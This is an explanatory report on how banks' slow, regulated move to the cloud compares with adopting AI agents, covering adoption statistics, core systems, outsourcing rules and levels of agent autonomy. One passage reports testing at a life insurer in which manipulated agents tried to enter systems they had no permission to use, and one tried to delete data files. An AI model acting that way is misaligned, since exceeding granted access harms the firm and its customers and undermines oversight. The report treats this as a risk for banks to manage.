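# What banks' move to the cloud predicts about AI agents in regulated industries

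## Cloud computing, AI agents and the comparison between them

Public cloud is computing that an organisation rents over the internet from a provider whose machines serve many customers at once. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Banks began renting from them in the early 2010s, under outsourcing rules written for older kinds of supplier by supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect banks. Ten years later nearly every bank used the cloud for something, but only a small share of banks' computing had moved there.

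Banks are now buying AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through software tools, for instance by looking up an account or issuing a refund. As with cloud computing, a handful of technology companies sell them, and the banks have to satisfy a supervisor. The cloud is therefore the obvious precedent for how agents will spread through banking and other regulated industries, though it is a better guide to some things than to others. Seeing which requires knowing in some detail what a bank does with each technology.

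### What a bank rents

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's reference text, describes cloud as a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and software that customers can use on demand, with almost no involvement from the provider's staff. The provider meters what each customer uses. It also moves work among its machines, so a bank generally doesn't know which machine holds its data, though it can often choose the country or data centre. A private cloud applies the same techniques for a single organisation.

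Providers sell cloud in three forms, which differ mainly in how much of the system the bank still has to manage. With software as a service, the bank rents a finished application, such as staff email. The provider runs everything underneath, while the bank decides who may log in and what data to put in. With platform as a service, the bank's own programmers might build a new feature for the mobile banking app with the provider's tools and run it on the provider's systems. The bank is then responsible for its own code and settings. With infrastructure as a service, the bank rents raw computing power and installs and secures nearly everything above the hardware, starting with the operating system. This suits a bank that recalculates its trading risks every night, because it needs a great many processors for a few hours and then none until the next evening.

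The cloud industry calls this division of labour "shared responsibility", a term that can mislead. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (2023), which drew on interviews with banks, insurers and cloud providers, found that contracts split security tasks between provider and customer, but that the financial firm remains ultimately responsible for all its data and systems, wherever they run. The split also leaves customers plenty of room for mistakes, and many security incidents start when a customer sets up a cloud service wrongly.

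Most firms the Treasury interviewed used both public cloud and their own data centres. They typically moved less critical applications first, to build understanding and confidence, and avoided using the public cloud for work that must never be interrupted.

### The core system

Above all, a bank must keep its core system running without interruption. This is the software that keeps its accounts, balances and payments. *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lists the functions a core always performs, which are managing accounts and customer records, posting deposits and withdrawals, processing loans and maintaining the bank's general ledger. Many American banks and credit unions run cores up to 40 years old, on mainframes (large central computers) and in programming languages that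 few people still learn. Decades of patches have made the parts of these systems hard to separate, and other services such as payments often depend on the same code.

Replacing all this at once can take several years and cost from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars, and bankers compare it to open heart surgery. Some banks prefer to replace it piece by piece. Zions, a regional bank in the western United States, replaced the lending part of its core first, because customers see less of it, and then the deposit part. It ran the old and new systems side by side and switched its branches over one at a time. Other banks keep the old core and attach a newer one to it through software connections. A few have put the whole core in the cloud, and Alcazar and colleagues named two, Seattle Bank and Mascoma Bank, both small.

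Banks fear a failure like the one at TSB, a British retail bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computing platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, affecting every branch and a large part of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Normal service did not return until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and its two regulators later fined it £48.65 million, as the Bank of England announced. A bank that moves its core system to the cloud risks the same kind of failure, and the savings on hardware look small by comparison.

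The regulators faulted TSB partly for failing to manage the risks of outsourcing to a critical supplier. Financial supervisors usually hold the bank responsible for outsourced work because they license the bank and may have no authority over the company that runs its computers. If a bank could transfer its duties along with the work, it could move any risk outside the supervisor's authority by outsourcing it. Outsourcing rules therefore leave the duties with the bank, which must learn enough about its suppliers to fulfil them.

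The gap between email and core systems is also why a single figure for "cloud adoption" is not very informative. Breadth of adoption is the share of firms that use a technology at all, and depth is the share of their work that runs on it. For cloud, people usually measure depth in workloads, where a workload is an application or process together with the computing it needs. A bank with its email in the cloud and its core systems on a mainframe adds as much to breadth as a bank that has closed its last data centre.

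### What an AI agent does

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent keeps working toward a goal. The usual design gives a large language model the goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to fetch a payment record, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit set by the bank. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (2026) emphasized that agents plan, reason and carry out complex goals by themselves. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding.

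Take a disputed payment. A customer tells her bank that she does not recognise a £180 card payment to an online shop. A case handler pulls up the payment and checks whether anyone confirmed it with a one-time passcode. He compares the device and the delivery address with her earlier purchases, looks for other complaints about the shop, and may ask the shop's bank for proof of the order. Then he refunds her or refuses, and writes to tell her. Every one of these steps is a lookup or an action in some system, so an agent with the right access could attempt any of them. Banks differ in how much they let it finish alone, and four levels of autonomy cover most of the range:

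1. The agent drafts. It gathers the records, summarises them and proposes a refund or a refusal, with a letter to match. The handler reads the file, decides, and enters the decision in the bank's systems himself.
2. The agent acts after approval. It sets up the refund and the letter, then waits. Once the handler approves, the agent makes the payment and sends the letter.
3. The agent acts unattended on internal work. Without asking anyone, it opens the case, collects the evidence, merges duplicate reports and passes the file to the right team. A person still decides about the refund.
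4. The agent acts unattended on customers' money or credit. It settles the dispute, pays or refuses, and informs the customer. A person sees the case only if she complains, or if it meets a condition for handing over, such as a sum above a set limit.

An unattended action (levels 3 and 4) is one that no person approves beforehand. A single agent can work at several levels within one case, and this is often sensible. For example, it can collect the evidence unattended and then wait for approval before moving any money.

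Engineers have used scales like this for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that both regulators and industry came to rely on. For agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. The user's role moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The agent consults an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a go-ahead, while an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. Because the scale measures how much the user is involved, it does not separate an agent that files documents unsupervised from one that refuses refunds unsupervised. That difference matters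 a great deal to a bank's supervisor, so this report splits unattended work in two.

The levels are less distinct in practice than in a numbered list. A handler with a long queue may adopt whatever the agent has drafted, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of published definitions and scales, lists over-reliance as a risk even at low autonomy. Approval has the same weakness, and Feng and colleagues left open the design question of how to stop users from drifting into meaningless approvals. Approval works better where there are few decisions to approve and the approver is an expert. The Financial Stability Board described a large international bank whose agent looks for new patterns of card fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. An analyst judging one proposed rule is probably a better check than a handler approving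 the 200th refund of the day.

Agents that do internal work can also cause harm. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights a case from the Board's final guidance in which a large life insurer found, in testing, that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The border between levels 3 and 4 depends on what happens to the customer, whichever system the agent uses. Closing a case as a duplicate may look like filing, but if an agent does it by mistake and the customer gets no refund as a result, it has made a decision about her money.

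Breadth and depth apply to agents too. A bank whose complaints team has one drafting agent counts towards breadth. Depth depends on both the share of disputes, loan files or payment checks that go through agents and the agents' level of autonomy, because a thousand drafts and a thousand unattended refunds are very different amounts of adoption.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

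Regulated firms buy both cloud computing and AI agents from a few outside vendors. The Treasury found that the cloud market is concentrated among a small number of providers. For AI, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, found that most firms build on models from outside suppliers rather than train their own from scratch. Some vendors are the same in both markets. Google, for example, trains models and rents out servers. So a bank that buys an agent has to do much of what it did when it first rented servers: examine the vendor, negotiate a contract, plan for the vendor's failure and explain itself to the supervisor.

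There is less agreement on who is to blame when an AI system goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, their most common answer, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors did. Firms (35%) and vendors (39%) most often said responsibility should be settled case by case. These answers do not change a firm's legal duties, though, and a bank that deploys an agent should expect to be held responsible for it, much as TSB was for its platform.

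The main difference between the technologies is that cloud changes where software runs, while an agent changes who makes decisions. Suppose a bank moves its card-dispute program from its own data centre to Azure. The program applies the same rules and should give the same answers, which the bank can check by running both copies and comparing the results, as Zions did with its two cores. If the bank gives disputes to an agent instead, the agent takes over part of a case handler's judgement, so there is no old copy to compare it with. The agent may weigh the evidence differently from the handler, and its own judgement may vary from one day to the next. When the agent and the handler disagree, somebody has to work out which was right.

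Banks have long used software to make decisions, such as statistical models that approve and decline credit card applications. These models take a fixed set of inputs and return a score, which the bank can test against the record of past loans. An agent, however, chooses and carries out its own steps. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, JPMorgan Chase listed risks including unauthorised or erroneous actions, disruption to connected systems and multi-step behaviour that is hard to monitor. It argued for controls in proportion to each system's autonomy. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported the Board's concern that such failures "can materialise at great speed".

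An agent is not much like a new member of staff either. The Board's draft had recommended that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the Board dropped the idea from the final guidance in October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. Such a trigger sends a case from level 4 back to level 2.

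How much the difference between cloud and agents matters depends on how much the agent does on its own. If it only drafts, a person still makes the decision, and buying it is much like renting any other software. If it pays and refuses refunds unattended, the hardest question is whether the bank can trust its decisions, and banks' experience with the cloud is little help in answering that. Agents can also avoid the hardest and slowest part of the move to the cloud, which was moving the core system, because they can work through connections to the core where it is. An old core may still be awkward to connect to.

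Because a bank must answer for what its agents do, it also has a reason to make demands of the companies behind them. Safety leverage is the power of regulated customers and their supervisors to make AI developers, the companies that train the models agents run on, improve or prove the safety of those models. They have this power because a bank that cannot satisfy its supervisor about an agent may have to leave it unused, and the developer would then lose a sale.

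## How fast banks moved to the cloud

Most of banks' core workloads have not moved to the cloud. In 2025 the consulting firm Accenture surveyed executives working with 78 of the world's largest banks and found that only 10% of core workloads had moved. People who treat the cloud as a precedent often say that banks took about a decade to move their core workloads, but that figure is roughly right only for how widely banks adopted the cloud.

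No authority measures how much of banking runs in the cloud. The U.S. Department of the Treasury noted in 2023 that the American financial sector had no common way to measure even its critical uses of cloud. The available figures come from surveys, most of them by companies that sell cloud computing or advice on moving to it. Their results vary widely, mainly because the questions and respondents differ.

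### Breadth and depth in 2021 and 2022

The best American figure for how many banks use the cloud comes from a 2021 survey by the American Bankers Association (ABA), the industry's main trade body. In the survey, which the Treasury cited, more than 90% of banks kept at least some data, applications or operations in the cloud. Over 80% placed themselves in an "adoption" or "early adoption" phase, and 5% called their use mature.

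Much of that broad adoption was rented software. About 91% of the banking industry used software as a service, according to another survey cited by the Treasury. In the ABA's survey, 43% of banks with anything in the cloud used platform as a service, and only 29% used infrastructure as a service, which a bank needs to move its own large systems.

The share of banks found to be using the cloud also depends on what a survey asks. Digitalisation World's *91% of banks and insurers have initiated their cloud journey* reported a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, in which the share that had started on the cloud rose from 37% in 2020 to 91% in 2023. If the ABA was right about 2021, Capgemini's figure for 2020 looks far too low. The most likely explanation is that a bank that used the cloud only for email would tell the ABA that it had something in the cloud, but would not tell Capgemini that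 it had begun a cloud journey. Capgemini also counted insurers. More than half of its respondents had moved only a minimal part of their core applications.

To measure how much of their work banks had moved, the Treasury relied on Accenture, whose first index put the average at 8% of banking workloads in 2021. Accenture's *What does it mean to be a bank in the cloud?* explains the method. Accenture surveyed 100 respondents, sorted workloads into four areas and averaged the areas with fixed weights, with the core counting for half. The average included banks that had moved nothing. Accenture warned that answers varied so widely that the average might not be statistically significant for the industry, but people who quote the 8% rarely mention this. In the same survey, 24% of North American banks had moved core services "partially", which could mean moving one small lending product.

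A year later the index had nearly doubled. Accenture's *Banks need a flight plan to navigate the cloud* (2022) put 15% of workloads in the cloud across nearly 100 banks, with large differences between areas:

| Area of the bank | Weight in the 2021 index | Share of workloads in the cloud, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise functions | 10% | 35% |
| Systems around the core | 25% | 20–21% |
| Data and analytics | 15% | 20–21% |
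| Core | 50% | 7% |

Applying the 2021 weights to the 2022 shares gives 15%, so Accenture seems to have kept the same weights. With the same answers, weighting all four areas equally would give 21%. Neither weighting is obviously correct, because there is no natural unit for adding a payroll application to a ledger that posts millions of transactions a night.

*Financial Institutions Need to Pursue Their Own Path to the Cloud*, a 2021 Boston Consulting Group study by Leybold, Hrishikesh and colleagues, likewise found that most financial institutions had no more than 15% of their "core IT workloads" in public cloud. That phrase must cover more than core systems as this report uses the term, because the study also found that most systems of record were still on the institutions' own premises, often on mainframes, with no current plans to move them to public cloud. The workloads that had moved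 were customer-facing ones, such as websites and mobile apps, along with analytics and fraud models. Banks with smaller technology budgets had moved more than the largest banks, since the cloud let them rent infrastructure at a scale they would never have built themselves.

### Core systems since 2022

Accenture put the share of banks' core workloads in the cloud at 7% in 2022 and 10% in 2025. The 2025 sample, unlike the 2022 one, included only very large banks, so the true change could be somewhat bigger or smaller than three points. These figures give little reason to think banks are moving everything off their mainframes.

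Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a financial research firm, interviewed 15 technology professionals by telephone between December 2025 and February 2026 for *Even AI can't take down the mainframe*. They worked at banks in North America, the United Kingdom and Europe, ranging from global institutions to small commercial lenders. According to the firm's August 2026 announcement, 92% of the executives said that more than half of their core banking applications relied on mainframes (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2026).

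With 15 respondents, each answer is about seven percentage points, so counts are clearer than percentages for their long-term plans. Four planned to modernise their old applications and stay on the mainframe, and three planned to maintain what they had without adding to it. Two planned to move everything off, and another two planned to phase the platform out. Seven of the 15 were therefore staying and four were leaving. The sample is too small to estimate a percentage well, but it is decent evidence that leaving is a minority plan.

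In the same study, senior executives at the largest banks preferred to move about 5% of applications off the mainframe each year. If that means 5% of the original stock, moving all of them would take 20 years. If it means 5% of whatever remains, moving 90% would take about 45 years. An application that leaves a mainframe may also move to the bank's own ordinary servers, so the move to public cloud is slower still.

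Other evidence, however, suggests that banks have moved important work to the cloud. Uptime Institute's *How financial institutions are using AI and cloud today* (2025) reported that many financial firms were running regulated workloads, some of them mission-critical, in public cloud. Forrester's *The New Major Cloud Adopters* described major banks in 2023 as relying heavily on public cloud for digital banking services. In the euro area, where large banks must file registers of their outsourcing contracts, Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, a law firm's summary, reported that more than 51% of large banks' cloud contracts supported critical or important functions.

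That last figure is compatible with the 10% because it counts contracts. EU rules class a function as critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law, and many functions besides core banking qualify. A bank with two cloud contracts, one for its mobile app and one for staff training videos, would have a figure of 50% even if its whole ledger were still on a mainframe.

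The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found from the same registers that external outsourcing of all kinds rose from 6.8% of administrative expenses to 7.2% at the end of 2023. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Banks outsourcing to the cloud* (2025) quotes ECB data showing that banks spent 13.5% more on cloud outsourcing in 2024 than in 2023. At that rate, spending would double in five and a half years. This is healthy growth but not a rush, and some of it will be for new work that never ran in a bank's data centre.

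### Why 54% does not fit

Norton Rose Fulbright's September 2025 article also repeats the most quoted figure in this field, that American financial firms run 54% of their workloads in the cloud. The figure comes from a survey that the Harris Poll ran for Google between December 2020 and January 2021. It is therefore older than Accenture's 15% for 2022, and the gap between the two does not show growth since then. Google Cloud's *The Financial Services Industry Sees Increasing Public Cloud Adoption as Driving Innovation* (2021) shows how the 54% arose.

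Harris surveyed 1,363 senior people in risk, compliance and IT at financial firms in ten countries, including 200 in the United States, according to Google Cloud's note on the method. The 54% covers only American firms whose main computing infrastructure was already cloud-based, so firms that ran mainly on their own machines do not lower it. The survey also defined "cloud-based" broadly. It counted a firm as hybrid if most of its employees used a mix of public cloud and on-premises systems, so a bank whose staff read their email in the cloud and did everything else on its own servers would count.

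The headline figure also seems to count the kinds of activity that executives considered fully moved, rather than the amount of computing. Across all countries, the equivalent average was 47% of workloads "fully adopted" on cloud. Google Cloud also reported the share of cloud-based firms that had fully moved each of eight activities, from data security to underwriting, and those shares average 45%. Underwriting had the lowest share, at 38%, and the list didn't include the ledger or the deposit system.

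Harris asked firms that used the cloud about their activities, while Accenture asked banks of all kinds about their workloads, with the core making up half the answer. Both sets of answers could be honest, but the 2021 figures of 8% and 54% measure different things and cannot be put on one trend line.

People have confused breadth and depth when discussing this number. ABA Banking Journal's *New Survey Finds Financial Service Companies Increasingly Using Cloud Tech* (2021) put the share of American firms using the cloud at 54%, two months after the ABA's own survey found that over 90% of banks used it.

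Later surveys with high figures need the same care. Capgemini's *World Cloud Report* (2025), a survey of 1,100 executives, found that 26% of financial firms had moved more than half of their workloads to hybrid cloud. A hybrid cloud includes the firm's own private systems, so a bank could be in that group with less than half of its workloads on a public cloud. Deloitte reported that a third of executives had migrated more than 40% of workloads and applications. Capgemini's ranking of services is close to the reverse of the ABA's. In Capgemini's survey, 84% of firms reported high use of infrastructure as a service and 28% had adopted software as a service. The two surveys were four years apart, and Capgemini asked about heavy use, but it is difficult to believe that banks had moved away from software as a service.

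### Capital One, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase

Capital One, a large American card lender and retail bank, moved quickly. In 2015 it announced that it was going all-in on Amazon Web Services. According to Forrester, this shocked an industry that mostly thought shared infrastructure was less secure. Capital One argued that it could meet its security requirements in the public cloud. It had eight data centres in 2014, planned to have three by 2018, and closed the last one in 2020.

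Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, a year before it finished moving to the cloud. In March, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured in front of one of its cloud applications. She used it to send a request to an internal Amazon service that gives temporary credentials to a customer's own machines. These credentials had more access than the firewall needed, and she used them to list and copy files from Capital One's storage. The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications going back to 2005, and included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. Capital One learned of the breach in July from a stranger's tip and announced it that month.

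In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Capital One's federal supervisor, fined the bank $80 million for moving significant operations to the public cloud without first setting up effective processes for assessing the risk, and for being slow to correct the weaknesses. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims. The supervisor lifted its order in 2022.

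The bank closed the last of its own data centres within months of the fine, which suggests that the breach hurt its finances and reputation but hardly delayed the move. It went from eight data centres to none in about six years, as a large bank whose management decided early and did not waver. Some of its processing may still run outside the public cloud, since a bank can buy services from vendors that run their own machines.

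Bank of America instead built a private cloud in its own data centres. In 2019 its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said this was saving the bank about $2 billion a year. He said the bank had cut its servers from 200,000 to 70,000 and its data centres from 60 to 23, but acknowledged that outside providers might eventually be cheaper. Later that year the bank joined IBM, the main maker of mainframes, in designing a public cloud to meet financial regulators' requirements. Like nearly all banks of its size, it kept its mainframes. As of 2021, Leybold and colleagues had not yet seen a workable cloud option for traditional mainframe work at scale.

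Bank of America got much of what cloud vendors advertise, including fewer machines and lower costs, while making little use of the public cloud. Measured by public cloud workloads, it would look slow next to Capital One, but whether it was slow depends on what it was trying to achieve.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, both built new data centres for a private cloud and rented from the public providers. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that about half of the bank's applications ran a large part of their workload in the public or private cloud, and he aimed for 70% by the end of that year. The 50% can't be compared directly with Accenture's 15% for the industry, because it includes private cloud and counts an application if a large part of it has moved.

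### The S-curve and the ten-year figure

New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts come round. The standard way to write this down is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share that has moved by time t, t0 is the date when half has moved, and k sets the speed. The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, the share that has moved divided by the share that has not. On an S-curve, the odds grow by the same factor, exp(k), every year. For any two points on the curve, k equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later odds to the earlier odds, divided by the number of years between them.

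The example behind many ten-year estimates starts with a survey that the digital consulting company Publicis Sapient (2022) ran with Google Cloud. Over two thirds of the banks wanted at least 30% of their applications and data in the cloud within three years. The Treasury described that as about triple the current rate, which would therefore be about 10%. The odds are 1 to 9 (0.111) at 10% and 3 to 7 (0.429) at 30%, an increase by a factor of 3.86. The natural logarithm of 3.86 is 1.35, and dividing by three years gives k = 0.45.

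Going from 10% to 90% means the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so at 0.45 a year the change takes 9.8 years. Starting from 10% in 2022, such banks would have half of their applications in the cloud by late 2026 and 90% by late 2031.

The estimate of a decade rests on a shaky starting point. In Publicis Sapient's announcement, "triple" refers to the number of banks with more than 30% of their applications in the cloud, though the company's online summary describes tripling the use of cloud by 2025. In the survey, 28% of banks were above 30%, 45% had between 11% and 30%, and 27% had at most 10%. Even if every bank were at the bottom of its group, the average would be 13%. With growth from 13% to 30% in three years, k falls to about 0.34, and going from 10% to 90% takes 13 years. If the true average was 20%, which is at least as plausible, it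 takes 24 years.

The error could also run in the opposite direction, because 30% was the least that those banks wanted and some will have wanted much more. The date is also slightly off, because the 250 banking leaders answered in September and October 2021, according to w.media's *Strong Ambition to Triple Cloud Use in Banks by 2025, but Obstacles* (2022). Correcting it moves the whole curve some months earlier but does not change k.

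The larger problem is that these were plans, collected by companies that sell cloud computing and help with moving to it. Bankers' plans for the cloud have a poor record. In the Harris survey, firms already using cloud expected to move another 27% of their workloads within 12 months. In 2021, 94% of banking executives told Accenture that at least half of their organisation's business would be in the cloud within three years. In 2022, 82% of 150 executives told Accenture that they would move more than half of their mainframe workloads, but Accenture had only asked banks already planning or carrying out such a move. Leybold and colleagues predicted in 2021 that adoption would be slower than most observers expected, and their prediction has been much more accurate.

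Accenture's index allows a rough check of whether banks reached 30% by 2025. The core was at 10% and makes up half the index, so the other three areas would have needed to average 50% for the total to reach 30%. They averaged 23% in 2022. They may have doubled in the next three years, since they nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022 alone, but making up for the core would have taken a great deal of migration in these easier areas. The core itself fell far short of the plan. A k of 0.45 would have taken it from 7% in 2022 to about 22% by 2025, more than twice what Accenture found.

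The same arithmetic applied to other pairs of points shows how much the "speed of cloud adoption" depends on what one measures:

| What moved | From | To | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and insurers that had started on cloud (Capgemini) | 37% in 2020 | 91% in 2023 | 0.95 | 4.6 |
| All bank workloads (Accenture) | 8% in 2021 | 15% in 2022 | 0.71 | 6.2 |
| Applications, as planned (Publicis Sapient) | 10% in 2022 | 30% in 2025 | 0.45 | 9.8 |
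| Core workloads (Accenture) | 7% in 2022 | 10% in 2025 | 0.13 | 34 |

Each row is based on a line through two points. The second row is especially unreliable because it covers a single year, just after the pandemic had pushed banks online. The last row is sensitive to rounding. If 7% was really 7.4% and 10% was really 9.6%, the 34 years become nearly 50. Rounding the other way could reduce them to about 25, but not to anywhere near ten.

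An S-curve also assumes that everything moves in the end. Coalition Greenwich expects mainframes and cloud to coexist, each doing the work it does best, so the curve for the core would level off well below 100%. If banks intend to move only 30% of the core, 10% is already a third of the way, but going from a tenth to nine tenths of that smaller total would still take about 27 years.

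## What slowed the move to the cloud

Supervisors' rules and banks' own old software both slowed the move to the cloud, though people in the industry disagree about which to blame. Old software seems to explain much more of why core systems stayed where they were. The rules mattered most in the early years, when banks were negotiating their first cloud contracts, and for banks that operate in many countries.

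### What a bank must do before it outsources

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common guidance for the EU's national bank supervisors, and its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017) lay out the process step by step. Broader texts have since replaced them, but the steps are much the same. Suppose a bank in 2018 wants to move its mobile payments system to a public cloud.

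The bank first decides how important the system is. It has to consider whether it could stay in business without the system, how an outage would affect its operations and revenue, and how badly a leak or corrupted data would hurt its customers. A payments system is obviously important. A tool that sends customers a summary of their spending is harder to classify, and the bank's lawyers and engineers may well disagree about it. If the bank decided a system was unimportant, the EBA waived only the duty to inform the supervisor. The other steps still applied, in proportion to the risk.

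Then the bank examines the supplier's finances, security and disaster plans. Cloud providers supply auditors' reports, most often a SOC 2 report, which follows an American accounting standard for reviewing a service company's controls. Banks told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that these reports were helpful but not enough to judge a particular service. Banks' own policies usually forbid them to rely on a vendor's claims, yet some could not get the actual results of security tests, and some learned how many data centres they depended on only when something broke. The bank also has to look into the provider's own suppliers. One person interviewed for *Cloud for financial services*, a 2025 study by the law firm Pinsent Masons and the British research programme FRIL, called that work "incredibly difficult, time consuming, expensive". This may be the slowest step for a small bank with few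 risk staff.

How much notifying the supervisor delays a cloud project depends on the country. An American bank has to notify its supervisor within 30 days after it signs the contract or the service starts, whichever comes first, so it doesn't have to wait for an answer. When the EBA surveyed 24 countries in Europe in 2015, some supervisors wanted notice in advance, some had to give their approval or run a security check, and some accepted an annual report. When the EBA consulted on its draft in 2017, some firms asked to report after signing, or once a year, instead of case by case. A bank that needs approval can't safely commit much money or staff to a migration before getting it.

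Early adopters often struggled to negotiate contracts with cloud providers. The EBA expected banks to secure audit rights for themselves and their supervisors, including access to the provider's premises. Providers also had to warn banks before changing important subcontractors, early enough for the banks to assess the risk, and to help if a bank left. But cloud providers rely on selling the same service on the same terms to thousands of customers. One early adopter told the Treasury that its provider's standard contract would have let the provider end the service without notice, though the bank eventually negotiated a notice period. The large providers now offer special terms for financial customers, but Pinsent Masons and FRIL heard that the result is a "jigsaw puzzle" of overlapping documents, which adds to legal costs.

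The bank must also write an exit plan, which explains how it would leave the supplier without interrupting its service to customers. The EBA wanted the plan to name alternatives and estimate the people and time needed, and wanted the bank to test it where appropriate. Firms replied that testing was impractical and suggested talking through the scenario instead. They had a point, because most of the exit plans the Treasury heard about assumed that leaving would take months to years, and a full test would mean building the payments system a second time somewhere else. Many banks made leaving easier by using open-source software instead of the provider's proprietary tools, but they gave up some of what they were paying for.

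Finally, the bank keeps a register of its cloud contracts. The EBA asked for an entry on every contract, important or not, listing the subcontractors, the country where the data sits, the date of the last risk assessment and a judgement of whether the provider would be easy, difficult or impossible to replace. Keeping the register is tedious for a bank with hundreds of contracts, but it doesn't delay a migration.

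There are few public figures for how long each step takes, but it is clearer which steps a bank has to repeat. Once a bank has examined Amazon and signed a contract, it can reuse most of that work for the next application, although it still has to classify the new system, assess its risks and plan how to move it off Amazon if necessary. So the rules require the most work for the first migration. Rewriting old software also gets easier with practice, but the bank has to do it again for every application. This is one reason to doubt that the rules explain why large banks have moved only a tenth of their core workloads, since many of them have had cloud contracts for years.

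### How the rules changed, 2012 to 2025

US bank supervisors addressed the cloud early. In 2012 the FFIEC, the council through which they coordinate examinations, issued a four-page statement, *Outsourced Cloud Computing*. The statement treated cloud as another form of outsourcing, with the same basic risks, and created no new duties. It listed questions for a bank to ask, such as whether its data would share servers with other customers' data and whether the provider could delete all the bank's data when the contract ended. It also warned that a bank might have to reject a provider that would not adapt to financial regulation, and that cloud might not suit every institution. A cautious compliance officer could easily have read this as advice to avoid the cloud.

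The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, was more welcoming. In its *Guidance for firms outsourcing to the 'cloud' and other third-party IT services* (2016), the FCA wrote that it saw no fundamental reason why firms could not use cloud services, including public cloud, within its rules. The guidance was not binding and explained duties that firms already had.

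The EBA's 2017 recommendations applied from July 2018 and supplemented general outsourcing guidelines from 2006. In 2015, 53% of the national frameworks that the EBA surveyed had adopted the 2006 guidelines in full, 38% in part and 8% not at all. The 2017 recommendations also made some concessions to how cloud providers work. Banks could share the cost of an audit with other customers, or rely on third-party certificates if they checked them properly. Providers had to tell banks about new subcontractors but did not need their consent.

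In 2019 the EBA merged the general and cloud texts into one set of outsourcing guidelines, extended them to payment and electronic money firms, and asked banks to bring older contracts into line by the end of 2021. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, published its own version in March 2021, after the UK had left the EU. According to Pinsent Masons and FRIL, the PRA's requirements were largely similar to the EBA's but also covered dealings with suppliers other than outsourcing. The PRA also stated that cloud can help a firm recover from local outages. In 2012, the American examiners had listed flexibility and speed among the benefits of cloud but treated disaster recovery mainly as a concern.

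The United States changed less. The FFIEC issued another cloud statement in 2020, but the NCUA (2020), which supervises American credit unions, noted that it contained no new regulatory expectations. In June 2023 the three federal bank supervisors replaced their separate guidance on suppliers with one document that covers all suppliers, from selection to the end of the contract.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turned much of this guidance into law. DORA requires banks to include certain clauses in their contracts with technology suppliers, with stricter clauses for services that support important functions, and to keep a register of all such contracts. Detailed standards under the act cover subcontracting. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In July 2025 the ECB published a guide to how it expects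 the banks it supervises to apply these rules to the cloud. The guide is not binding, but a bank that ignored it would have to explain why at its next inspection.

### Whether clearer rules sped adoption up

Supervisors hoped that clearer rules would bring more firms to the cloud. The FCA wrote in 2016 that firms and providers were unsure how its rules applied and that this might be a barrier. In 2017 the EBA called the uncertainty a barrier, and respondents to its consultation agreed. Banks and cloud providers both benefit from blaming unclear rules, so their agreement proves little by itself. The supervisors' own admission is stronger evidence, because unclear rules reflect badly on them.

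There are few signs that anyone expected the guidance to have a large effect, though. According to the UK Regulatory Policy Committee's *Guidance for firms outsourcing to the 'cloud'* (2017), the FCA expected the effect to be small and thought it disproportionate to quantify it fully. The committee, which checks official estimates of what regulation costs or saves businesses, accepted a net benefit to business of £0.0 million a year. That estimate covers direct costs and savings, so it would miss a firm that moved to the cloud two years sooner because of the guidance, but it suggests that the FCA did not expect a surge in cloud adoption.

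The adoption figures fit a modest effect from clarifying the rules. American rules on cloud hardly changed between 2012 and 2021, yet nearly all American banks were using it by 2021. Europe's main regulatory texts came out between 2016 and 2021, and adoption broadened in those years, but the pandemic was also pushing banks online. Banks have moved few of their core systems to the cloud since 2022, though most of the clarifying was done by then.

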